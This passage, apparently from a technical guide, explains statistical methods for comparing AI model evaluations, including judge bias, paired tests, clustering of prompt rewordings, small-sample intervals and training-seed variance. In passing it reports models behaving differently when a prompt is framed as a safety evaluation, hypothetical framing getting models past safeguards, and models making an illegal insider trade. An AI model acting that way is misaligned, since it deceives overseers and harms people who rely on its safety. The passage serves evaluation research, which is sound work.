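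### Errors that the judges share

Averaging over judges and wordings reduces the error from their disagreements, but it can't remove a bias they all share. Zhu and colleagues define their method's target as the full panel's average score, so that target includes any shared bias. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that automated judges can prefer longer replies, a particular style or certain keywords. Fine-tuning can easily change all of these features without changing how safe a model is.

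Suppose variants A and B each give unsafe replies 10% of the time, but B surrounds its unsafe replies with disclaimers. Every judge on the panel catches 90% of A's unsafe replies and 70% of B's. The measured rates are 9% and 7%, so B appears safer by 2 points. Adding judges and replies would shrink the standard error until this gap was highly statistically significant, even though the true gap is zero.

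AISI proposes statistical models that estimate the tested models' scores and the judges' reliability together. In the example above, where the judges all agree, such a statistical model would also need human ratings to detect the error. The evaluator could have people label a random sample of replies from each variant, including replies that the judges called safe, and calculate the judges' error rates for A and B separately. The judges' overall accuracy would not be enough, because it would average the 90% and the 70%.

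## Two training checkpoints on SWE-bench: what paired testing gains

Coding tests avoid unreliable judges, because a program either passes its checks or fails. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. Wang uses it to compare two training runs, A and B, that started from the same checkpoint. Each later checkpoint attempted every task once, and B scored higher than A throughout. Would B's lead hold on other bugs of the same kind?

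Wang found no meaningful difference in an unpaired analysis, which ignores the fact that both runs were tested on the same tasks, because A came out ahead in many random redraws of the 500 tasks. Pairing the scores task by task put the gap at 1.7 standard errors (z = 1.7). Wang calls this result "slightly significant", but its p-value is about 0.09, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Averaging each run's scores over five consecutive checkpoints before pairing them raised z to 3.5, with a p-value of about 0.0005.

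### Data noise and rollout noise

Wang separates rollout noise, which Wang calls prediction noise, from data noise. Data noise comes from the choice of items, and it exists even when a model always gives the same answer. Suppose A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The number A gets right would still vary between sets of 100 questions, with an SD of 5, so B's lead of two is weak evidence that B is better.

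The law of total variance splits the variance of a single score into these two parts:

variance of a score = (variance across items of the model's average score) + (average variance between rollouts on one item)

Suppose two models both average 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it has only data noise, while the other solves every task half of the time and has only rollout noise. A single score has a variance of 0.25 for either model, but extra rollouts per task make only the second model's average score more precise.

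For a paired difference the law becomes

variance of the difference = (variance across items of the gap between the models' averages) + (A's average rollout variance) + (B's average rollout variance)

The first term, data noise, corresponds to the model-by-prompt interaction in the earlier formula, so it is small when the same items are hard for both models, as is usual for closely related models. For the two runs on SWE-bench, the standard error from data noise was about one-sixth of that from rollout noise. For pairs of finished models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the ratio was typically less than one-half.

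An evaluator who runs the whole test five times can measure these parts far better by comparing the five answers within each item than by comparing the five totals. In Wang's example with 100 items, an estimate based on the totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the answers within items. The estimate of data noise also needs a correction, because an average of five answers still contains a fifth of the rollout variance. On MATH500, leaving out that correction produced errors of around 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

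### How the same lead can give z = 1.2 or z = 3.6

This example uses round numbers close to Wang's results. Each run solves about half of the 500 tasks. B solves 72 that A misses, and A solves 53 that B misses, so B leads by 19 tasks, or 3.8 percentage points.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one checkpoint per run | 3.2 | 1.2 |
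| Paired, one checkpoint per run | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Paired, five checkpoints per run | 1.05 | 3.6 |

The last row is calculated by assuming the one-to-six ratio of data noise to rollout noise and dividing only the rollout variance by five. Wang calculates that averaging over 36 answers would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

Averaging over checkpoints takes little extra work, since anyone who plots a training curve has already scored them. However, it estimates the gap between the two runs over a stretch of training, rather than at a single checkpoint, and assumes that the gap stays roughly constant there. To compare two particular checkpoints, such as two candidates for release, the evaluator should draw several answers per task from each. Neither method shows whether new training seeds would produce the same gap.

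Many researchers check whether two training curves stay apart, which Wang shows can mislead. In Wang's example, the answers to a random half of a 100-question test leak into each run's training data, and the models can solve only the leaked questions. If B happens to receive a few more answers than A, its curve will settle above A's and stay there, although B is no better on new questions. The curves show rollout noise but not data noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. On SWE-bench, the data noise was small enough for the curves to be a fair guide.

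### HumanEval: from 11 points to between 2 and 4

HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. Wang calculates how large the gap between two models' scores must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level when each model solves about half the problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
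| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing cancels most of the data noise, and averaging removes most of the rollout noise. They help equally here because each kind of noise makes up about half of a model's variance.

If the true gap equals one of these thresholds, the test will miss it half the time. To be detected with 80% power, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors rather than 1.96. That is about 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

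### The paired test in practice

In a paired test, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item, then calculates the mean difference, its standard error and a 95% interval. With one yes-or-no score per item, only the items on which the models disagree matter. The z-score is approximately B's wins minus A's wins, divided by the square root of the number of disagreements. In the SWE-bench illustration this is 19/√125, or 1.7. Statisticians call this the sign test or, for yes-or-no data, McNemar's test.

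The test has several versions, which rarely lead to different conclusions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated five of them with 500 items and found that every false alarm rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. But the versions can give different verdicts when the p-value is close to the threshold. A 0.46-point difference between two models on a 10,042-question benchmark had a p-value of 0.049 under one version and 0.054 under another. An evaluator should therefore choose a version before seeing the scores.

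Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and interval, the correlation between the two models' scores, and the number of items. Miller also suggests eliminating rollout noise when the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", by using the probability the model assigns to that token as the score. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of one model's score by two-thirds. Drawing two answers per question cuts it by one-third, and drawing four cuts it by half. Using token probabilities suits agree-or-disagree questionnaires, but not tests where the model writes a long reply or reasons first.

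Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of rollout noise. In the same evenly spread example, but with true/false questions, a model at temperature 0 always gives its more likely answer. Its rollout variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but its data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and more rollouts can no longer reduce any of it. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and rollout noise at 0.8, while the total barely changed. In a behavioural test, lowering the temperature can also change the behaviour, as it did in the insider-trading scenario.

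Comparing more than two checkpoints raises the chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair showed a significant difference in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the threshold by six, known as the Bonferroni correction, lowered this to 4%.

### When all rewordings of a scenario form one cluster

The paired test assumes that items are independent, but rewordings of the same scenario are not. If B flatters more than A about a short story, it will probably do so under every wording of that request, so all rewordings of the scenario form one cluster.

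In this invented test, six scenarios have three rewordings each. The figures are B's flattery score minus A's, after averaging over rollouts.

| Scenario | Difference under each rewording | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | +11, +16, +15 | +14 |
| Business plan | +5, +2, −1 | +2 |
| Student essay | +7, +8, +12 | +9 |
| Medical self-diagnosis | −9, −4, −5 | −6 |
| Song lyrics | +13, +8, +15 | +12 |
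| Political opinion | +2, −4, −1 | −1 |

The 18 differences average 5 points, with an SD of 7.8. If the evaluator treats them as independent, the standard error is 7.8/√18, or 1.8. The gap is then 2.7 standard errors, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.6, so B seems clearly more flattering.

Miller's correction first subtracts the average gap from every difference, then adds up the resulting deviations within each cluster:

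clustered standard error = √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²) / (number of differences)

For the short story, the deviations are 6, 11 and 10, which add up to 27. The totals for the six scenarios are 27, −9, 12, −33, 21 and −18, and their squares add up to 2,808. The standard error is √2,808/18, or 2.9. The gap is now 1.7 standard errors, and its interval runs from −0.8 to 10.8. If the deviations within a scenario were unrelated, they would mostly cancel and the correction would change little.

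Adding rewordings makes the mistake worse. With 30 similar rewordings per scenario, the uncorrected standard error would fall to about 0.6, and the gap would appear to be more than eight standard errors. The clustered standard error would stay near 2.9 because there would still be only six scenarios. Averaging within each scenario and running an ordinary paired test on the six averages gives a standard error of 3.2, which is slightly safer because Miller's formula underestimates the standard error when there are few clusters.

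The size of the correction varies between real tests. MGSM, one of Miller's examples, contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, much like a scenario with ten rewordings. Accounting for clustering made the standard error of one model's score 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per cluster, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

Pairing removes the part of a cluster's difficulty that both models share, so the clustering correction for a gap between models can differ from the correction for a single score. Kotawala measured the correction for gaps between neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, treating the test's 14 subjects as clusters. It multiplied the standard error by about 1.4 for the median pair. For one pair it multiplied the standard error by 5.6, because one model's 6.6-point lead over the other came mostly from particular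 subjects.

Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever the evaluator sampled from a larger population. An evaluator who cares only about those 14 subjects has not sampled them, and so does not need to cluster by subject. In most behavioural tests the evaluator samples scenarios, each with its own set of rewordings, so the scenario is the unit to cluster on.

### Resampling whole scenarios

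The paired bootstrap estimates the same error by simulation. The evaluator draws six scenarios at random from the six, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each scenario keeps all its rewordings and both models' scores. She calculates the average gap, repeats this thousands of times and takes the SD of the results. In the flattery example this gives 2.9, the same as Miller's formula. Resampling the 18 differences separately would give 1.8 again. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes a function that resamples whole clusters (*evalci*, 2026).

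A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the two models behave alike, each scenario's average difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six scenarios allow 64 combinations of signs, and 12 of them give an average gap of at least 5 points in either direction, so the p-value is 12/64, or 0.19. Flipping each of the 18 differences separately would give about 0.02. With many scenarios, the test uses random sign flips instead of every combination. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses 10,000 random flips to check whether scores vary more between reruns of an agent than between reruns of its judge.

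Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Wang shows that the variance formula, the bootstrap and the sign test give nearly the same answer for ordinary paired data. Resampling is more useful for checking a result that depends on very few items.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when the prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 items, each in two paraphrases under three framings, and collected seven replies to each version, for 840 replies per model. They compared OLMo-3 7B before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. With errors clustered by item, that training appeared to change how the evaluation framing affected harmful compliance (p = 0.025), but the p-value rose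 to 0.18 when they resampled whole items.

Burnat and Davidson attribute the rise to a known problem with standard errors for rare events, and note that 99.5% of the resamples kept the same sign. The data were also very uneven, with one item producing 29 of the trained model's 48 harmful replies. About a third of the resamples would leave that item out.

Resampling by cluster can widen confidence intervals without changing the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, six comparisons share each set of background papers. Resampling the 200 sets rather than the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11–27% wider, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

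### A rule of thumb for published scores

When only two average scores are published for a test with right-or-wrong answers, Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score as an approximation for the standard error of the difference. For a score of 70% on the 500 SWE-bench tasks, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points, so a gap needs to be about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level.

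The rule works because most tasks are either easy or hard for a given model, with fewer in between. Under the curve that Wang fits to this pattern, exactly half of a model's variance is rollout noise and the other half comes from the data. If two models have the same chance of success on every task, pairing cancels the data variance of both and leaves their rollout noise, which adds up to one model's total variance.

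For two models with similar accuracy, the rule is exact when their scores have a correlation of 0.5. At the correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reports for frontier models, it is off by 30% at most. Kotawala's results also fit it. In 40 comparisons of open models, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, close to the factor of 2 that the rule implies. (Kotawala credits the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula in fact assumes pairing.)

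The rule fails when a test is easy to guess and the models score near chance, because lucky guesses are independent. The standard error of the difference then approaches 1.4 times that of one score. The rule also fails when two models give almost identical answers. One pair on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard had a correlation of 0.99, so the true standard error of their difference was about one-seventh of the rule's estimate. The rule does not cover averaged rollouts or clustered items, and Wang's measurements are not corrected for clustering.

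### Does rollout noise also dominate in behavioural tests?

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and Wang says it remains to be seen how well the findings apply elsewhere. The claim that rollout noise usually exceeds data noise is therefore unproven for flattery, deception or refusal. Wang's explanation is that language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions are hard for them. Fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour in only some scenarios could easily break this pattern.

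*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, seems to follow the same pattern. It reran 100 scenarios three times with each of three models. Rollout noise alone gave each model's failure rate an SD of 3.6 to 4.1 points. A rate over 100 independent yes-or-no scenarios cannot have a standard error above 5 points, so rollout noise must make up at least half of each model's variance. It would also exceed data noise in a comparison of two of these models, unless one tended to fail where the other succeeded. A gap of less than about 10 points between two single runs of 100 scenarios could be rollout noise. *FIGS* advises caution with gaps of a few points.

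The creativity scores from the bottle test are less clear. Rollout noise was much larger than data noise for the two Qwen models, but for GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 the variance from data noise was more than twice the variance from rollout noise.

The balance between rollout error and data error also depends on how many rollouts the evaluator averages. In the comparison between Llama-3.3-70B and a steady second model under four company names, the rollout error would have been about three times the data error with one trial per name, and equal to it with about ten.

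## Fourteen models, three alignment tests and too few base prompts

A behavioural test run on a small budget can have both too few items and too few rollouts. In 2026 a team at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, spent five days testing whether rewording an alignment test changes how models behave. They expected more capable models to react less to rewording, and changes in tone or framing to matter more than typos and formatting.

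The team took two base prompts from MASK, which tests honesty; two from APE, which tests whether a model attempts to persuade the user; and three from their own sycophancy test. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each. Fourteen models answered every base prompt 20 times and every variation four times. AI judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on honesty and persuasion and scored sycophancy from 0 to 1. The final run cost about $80.

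The results showed no clear trend supporting either expectation, and effects that appeared in one model or test usually did not appear in others. The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy, though less in more capable models.

The team was wary of this result. It is one combination picked out of many, and the link with capability came largely from the weaker Llama models. Running 26 variations on three tests gives 78 averages, and about four of them would pass a 5% significance test by luck even if no variation had any effect. Earlier research gives the result some support, having found that hypothetical framing can get models past their safeguards. The team also named the small number of base prompts as a weakness.

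### Two prompts leave one degree of freedom

This design can rarely show that one model is more honest than another. Suppose model B gives more dishonest replies than model A on both base prompts, by 20 points on one and 30 on the other. The average gap is 25 points, with a standard error of 5. A gap of five standard errors would have a p-value below one in a million with many prompts, but with two the p-value is 0.13 and the 95% interval runs from −39 to 89 points.

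The reason is that an SD estimated from two values has only one degree of freedom, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 12.7. The result is significant only if the larger of the two differences is at most 17% larger than the smaller. For 80% power, the true gap would have to be about 16 standard errors, compared with 2.8 in a large test. A third base prompt, as in the sycophancy test, lowers the threshold to 4.3 standard errors and the required gap to about 5.7. A sign-flip permutation test could never find a significant difference, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with two prompts and 0.25 with three.

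The 26 variations don't solve this problem, because all the rewordings of a base prompt form one cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such clusters on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem template. A model's score varied between random draws of 100 problems with an SD of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

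Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low. The method did much worse on SWE-bench, where the clusters are the software projects the bugs come from. Intervals from two projects contained the true score 53% of the time, and intervals from a single project never did, because one cluster gives no information about how clusters differ.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate that information from a pilot or from earlier results. If a share ρ of the variance lies between clusters, then V variants per cluster multiply the variance of the average by about

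1 + (V − 1) × ρ

On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. Widening the ordinary interval for 10 templates by the square root of this factor, about 2.8, brought coverage close to 95%. If ρ were as high for the ARENA prompts, the 52 variations on the honesty test would provide less information than three unrelated prompts. The actual ρ for these prompts could be very different, since Qiu found that it varies between models as well as between benchmarks. When comparing two models, the evaluator should calculate ρ from the differences between their scores.

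The ARENA design called for 248 replies per model on the honesty test. The same number of replies, split as two for each of 124 different base prompts, would have lowered the threshold from 12.7 to 1.98. This would have been better for comparing models, though the team's main question was about wording.

### A 22-point change from chance alone

The team also asked whether the variations changed scores by more than chance would. They used the absolute change, which ignores direction, because a variation might make one model more sycophantic and another less so.

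Chance alone can produce large absolute changes. If a model is dishonest half the time under every wording, the average of four replies has a variance of 0.25/4 and the average of 20 has a variance of 0.25/20. The difference between these averages has an SD of √0.075, or about 27 percentage points. This difference is roughly normally distributed around zero, so its average absolute size is about 0.8 times its SD, or about 22 points.

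This average would stay near 22 points however many variations were tested, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative changes from cancelling out. It also depends on the model's baseline. At a true rate of 5%, the expected change is only about 8 points. A model near 50% can therefore look much more sensitive to wording than one near 5%, even if neither reacts to wording.

As a control, the team measured how much scores changed when they repeated the base prompt. This removes the effect of rollout noise only if the repeats are grouped in the same way as the real comparison. At a rate of 50%, comparing four of the 20 repeats with the other 16 gives an expected change of 22 points, which is a fair match for the real comparison. Comparing ten with ten gives 18 points, which would make the variations seem to have an effect when they had none. Comparing single replies with the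 average of the rest gives 50 points, which could hide a real effect. The team describes the control only as the change when the same prompt is repeated, so it is unclear how the repeats were grouped.

If the groups did match, the sycophancy result is fairly strong. Almost all of the 14 models changed more when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. If wording had no effect, about half would be expected to do so, and the chance of 12 or more doing so would be less than 1%. The pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion. The sycophancy result applies only to three base prompts, and it doesn't show that any two models differ.

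Squared changes are easier to correct for rollout noise than absolute ones. The evaluator can subtract the noise's expected contribution, as in the mean-squares calculation, and the remainder should average near zero if wording has no effect.

### Error bars for four replies, or for twenty

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests in which the true rate was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, then counted how often each type of interval contained that rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95%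 of the time.

The failures are most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a model never shows the behaviour, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, falsely implying certainty. With 20 replies, the interval extends below zero for any observed rate between 0% and 16%. Bowyer and colleagues saw both faults in intervals for real models on a 20-question tool-use test.

They consider three alternatives. The table compares these with the usual interval for the numbers of replies in the ARENA design.

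| Replies showing the behaviour | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 49% | 0% to 60% | 1% to 52% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 0% to 25% | 1% to 24% |
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% | 30% to 70% |

The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the possible true rate. With 20 replies, a true rate of 16% has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is just compatible with observing no cases. When there are no cases in n replies, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

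The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how likely each rate is before the test. With a uniform prior, observing S cases in N replies gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution for the true rate, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

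These alternatives matter most for rare behaviours. If the true rate is 5%, four replies will probably contain no cases, and the usual interval contains the true rate only 19% of the time, rising to 64% with 20 replies. The Wilson interval contains it 99% of the time with four replies and 92% with 20.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference between two models on a small test. Suppose model A gives no dishonest replies in 20 attempts at one prompt, and model B gives three. With uniform priors, the probability that B has the higher rate is 95%. Fisher's exact test, which tends to be overcautious on small samples, gives a p-value of 0.23. The two results are closer than they look, because a 95% probability in one direction roughly corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

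Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage, because they draw the true rates from the same uniform prior that the method assumes. When the researchers drew the rates from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples but generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the usual intervals did.

These intervals apply only to the prompts tested. In simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

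### Scores near 0% and 100%

Many of the ARENA models scored close to 0 or 1 on the base prompts. An item can't distinguish between two models that both score 0 on it. The insider-trading test, for example, can't distinguish between the models that never made the illegal trade.

A floor effect can also make a model look robust. Suppose hypothetical framing multiplies the odds of a sycophantic reply by 1.65 for every model. A model that starts at 50% rises to 62%, while one that starts at 2% rises only to about 3%. If more capable models start closer to 0%, they will change by fewer percentage points. This could explain part of the link between capability and the effect of hypothetical framing in the ARENA data.

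An evaluator can use a pilot to find items on which the models score between the extremes. The results then describe behaviour on such items, so the evaluator shouldn't use them to estimate how often the behaviour occurs overall. The evaluator also mustn't choose items based on which model scored higher in the pilot.

### Pooling information across items and models

A uniform prior for each model leaves out what the evaluator knows about the others. If 13 models are dishonest in about 10% of replies and the fourteenth is dishonest in four out of four, part of that result is probably luck. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, accounts for this by estimating each model's rate together with how much rates vary between models, and moving each estimate towards the group average. Evaluators can do the same for items or groups of items. This is called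 partial pooling, because it lies between treating all the rates as equal and estimating each one separately.

In a simplified version, the estimate for one item is

group average + w × (observed rate − group average)

where

w = (variance between items) / (variance between items + rollout variance / number of replies)

Suppose the group average is 50%, the true rates vary between items with an SD of 15 points, and single replies have a variance of 0.25. If a model shows the behaviour in all four replies to an item, w is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0625), or 0.26, and the estimate is 63%. If it shows the behaviour in all 20 of 20 replies, w is 0.64 and the estimate is 82%.

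HiBayES makes these adjustments in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. Its priors are also in log-odds. The prior for the overall average has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, which puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies is 4.6 SDs below the mean, so with little data this prior would make rare behaviours look more common than they are.

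The prior on differences between models can be even stricter. An example comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the SD between models. For rates near 50%, the gap between two models' averages then has a prior SD of only about 3.5 points. The example used about 8,000 questions, so the data could outweigh the prior. In a test the size of ARENA's, the same prior would pull a real gap of 20 points noticeably towards zero.

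Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative. They argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, since evaluators usually have some idea of how hard a test is and how well similar models have performed. They recommend simulating scores from the priors before fitting the data, to check that the scores are plausible. An evaluator can reasonably expect small differences between closely related variants, but should also report the result under a wider prior. If the conclusion changes, the data are too weak to settle it.

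Partial pooling can't make up for missing base prompts. Two prompts provide very little information about how much the gap between models varies from prompt to prompt, so the prior largely determines the estimate of that variance, and therefore the width of the interval.

In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently when one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small samples. For example, a model that shows a behaviour in two of four replies has a Bayesian interval of 15% to 85%, and one that shows it in 10 of 20 has an interval of 30% to 70%. Under the rule, the two would count as equivalent even though the first model's rate is almost unknown. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check whether it contains only differences too small to matter.

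HiBayES also offers a beta-binomial model for items that AI models nearly always pass or nearly always fail. It lets success rates vary more between tasks than an ordinary binomial model does. It fitted better on GAIA, a 165-task test of AI agents, where most success rates over ten attempts were 0% or 100%. This makes the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but such tasks still do little to distinguish the AI models.

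### Cues that are meant to change behaviour

ARENA's variations included typos and formatting changes, which ideally wouldn't affect honesty or sycophancy, and changes of tone and framing, which might. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) study changes of tone and framing in *SyPS*. They gave nine open-weight models each item in a neutral form and with seven cues, such as the user sounding confident, expressing distress or asking for reassurance, or an instruction to judge independently.

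Huang and colleagues' items include 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, and posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A model counts as sycophantic if it agrees with the statement or sides with the writer. To separate the effect of a cue from that of its wording, they wrote two paraphrases each for three of the cues and tested them on some of the items. The table shows the change in the sycophancy rate relative to the neutral prompt, in percentage points.

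| Cue | Statements, original wording | Statements, paraphrases | Forum posts, original wording | Forum posts, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asks for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Asking for reassurance had a much larger effect than rewording the request. The effect of distress on the statements was so small that its direction changed with the wording. Each paraphrase figure averages two wordings, so the table may understate how much individual wordings differ.

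Huang and colleagues also give each item a sensitivity score, the average absolute difference between the yes-or-no labels of its eight versions. This score has the same weakness as ARENA's absolute changes. A model that ignored every cue but was sycophantic at random half of the time would score 0.5 on average, more than twice the 0.234 that Llama 3.2 3B scored on the statements. The interval around 0.234 is narrow (0.230 to 0.238) because there are many items, but adding items doesn't remove the bias caused by rollout noise. Repeating each prompt would show how much of the score is noise. The changes in the table don't have this problem, because they keep their signs and the noise mostly cancels across items.

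When comparing two model variants, an evaluator should treat each cue as a separate condition, treat its wordings as a sample, and report the gap between the variants for each cue. Suppose variant B is 16 points more sycophantic than variant A when users ask for reassurance, but no different under the neutral prompt and the other six cues. Averaging over all eight conditions would shrink the gap to 2 points.

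## Fine-tuned variants and the random seed

More prompts, rollouts and judges make a comparison between two particular models more precise, but they can't show whether the same training would produce the same difference again. Fine-tuning is partly random. The training seed, a random number chosen at the start, determines the initial values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed produces a different model, which may flatter or refuse more often.

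Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats and finds that it flatters more than a version fine-tuned on other data. The company could make a checkpoint claim, that this particular model flatters more than the other, or a recipe claim, that training on customer-service chats makes models flatter more. The checkpoint claim is all it needs to choose which model to release. The recipe claim needs several training runs per recipe, because testing a single model on more prompts and rollouts doesn't measure how much runs of the same recipe differ.

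### Five models from each recipe

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama models scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

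Some of that 9-point spread is rollout noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. For a score near 0.78, this noise could have an SD of up to 2 points, which would typically put up to 4.6 points between the highest and lowest of five scores. The researchers also singled out this case as the most extreme of 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. At that upper limit, rollout noise alone could make the largest of 20 spreads about 8 points. The scores at temperature 0 are better evidence about seeds, because any spread in them comes from training.

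Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every setting, so the claim about the fine-tuning recipe is well supported for these models and datasets. Fraser and colleagues are less sure about the effect of temperature. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, and they warn that a researcher with only one seed might have reached a different conclusion. The overlap doesn't show that one seed could mislead, because the same five models answered at both temperatures and each model should be compared with itself.

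### Adding training runs to the formula

Let S be the number of training runs per recipe, and let the seed variance be the variance of the runs' true average scores. If every run answers the same P prompts R times, then

variance of the gap between recipes = 2 × (seed variance) / S + 2 × (interaction variance) / P + 2 × (rollout variance) / (S × P × R)

Only more training runs can reduce the variance that comes from training seeds. Wang explains why training seeds differ from the random seeds used to sample replies. Sampling seeds act independently on each question, so their effects average out over many questions. A training seed can push the answers to many questions in the same direction.

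Runs can also differ on individual prompts even when their averages agree. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a competition entry, two seeds both had a 3.9% error rate but disagreed on 17 test items. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, under five seeds. Pairs of seeds gave the same answer on 98% of items in a sentiment test but only 72% in a logical inference test. These differences add a term divided by S × P, which the formula leaves out because it is usually small when there are many prompts.

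In an invented example, model B scores 5 points higher than model A on a flattery test with 100 shared prompts and 10 rollouts per prompt. The interaction SD is 5 and the rollout SD is 20, as in the first flattery example. Each model comes from one training run of its own recipe, and scores from repeated runs of either recipe would have an SD of 4 points.

| Claim | Runs per recipe | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
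|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B flatters more than model A | 1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 to 7.2 |
| B's recipe produces more flattery | 1 | 5.8 | 0.9 | −6.3 to 16.3 |
| B's recipe produces more flattery | 5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 to 10.2 |
| B's recipe produces more flattery | 13 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 8.4 |

The evidence that B flatters more than A is very strong (p = 0.00001). The same data give almost no support to the claim about recipes (p = 0.39), and unlimited prompts and rollouts would lower the standard error for that claim only from 5.8 to 5.7. The evaluator would need 13 training runs per recipe to detect a true 5-point effect with 80% power.

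The table assumes that the evaluator knows the seed SD. One run per recipe gives no information about it, so she would have to use an estimate from similar training runs. With several runs per recipe, she can average each run's score over the prompts and compare the two sets of averages with a t-test. Five runs per recipe give eight degrees of freedom and raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31, while two runs per recipe raise it to 4.30.

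*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* describes an apparent effect that disappeared with more runs. With the seed used for the competition, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, which looked like a benefit of more data. The team then trained at all four training set sizes with three new seeds, and the average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size.

### A 7.7-point difference with nothing changed but the seed

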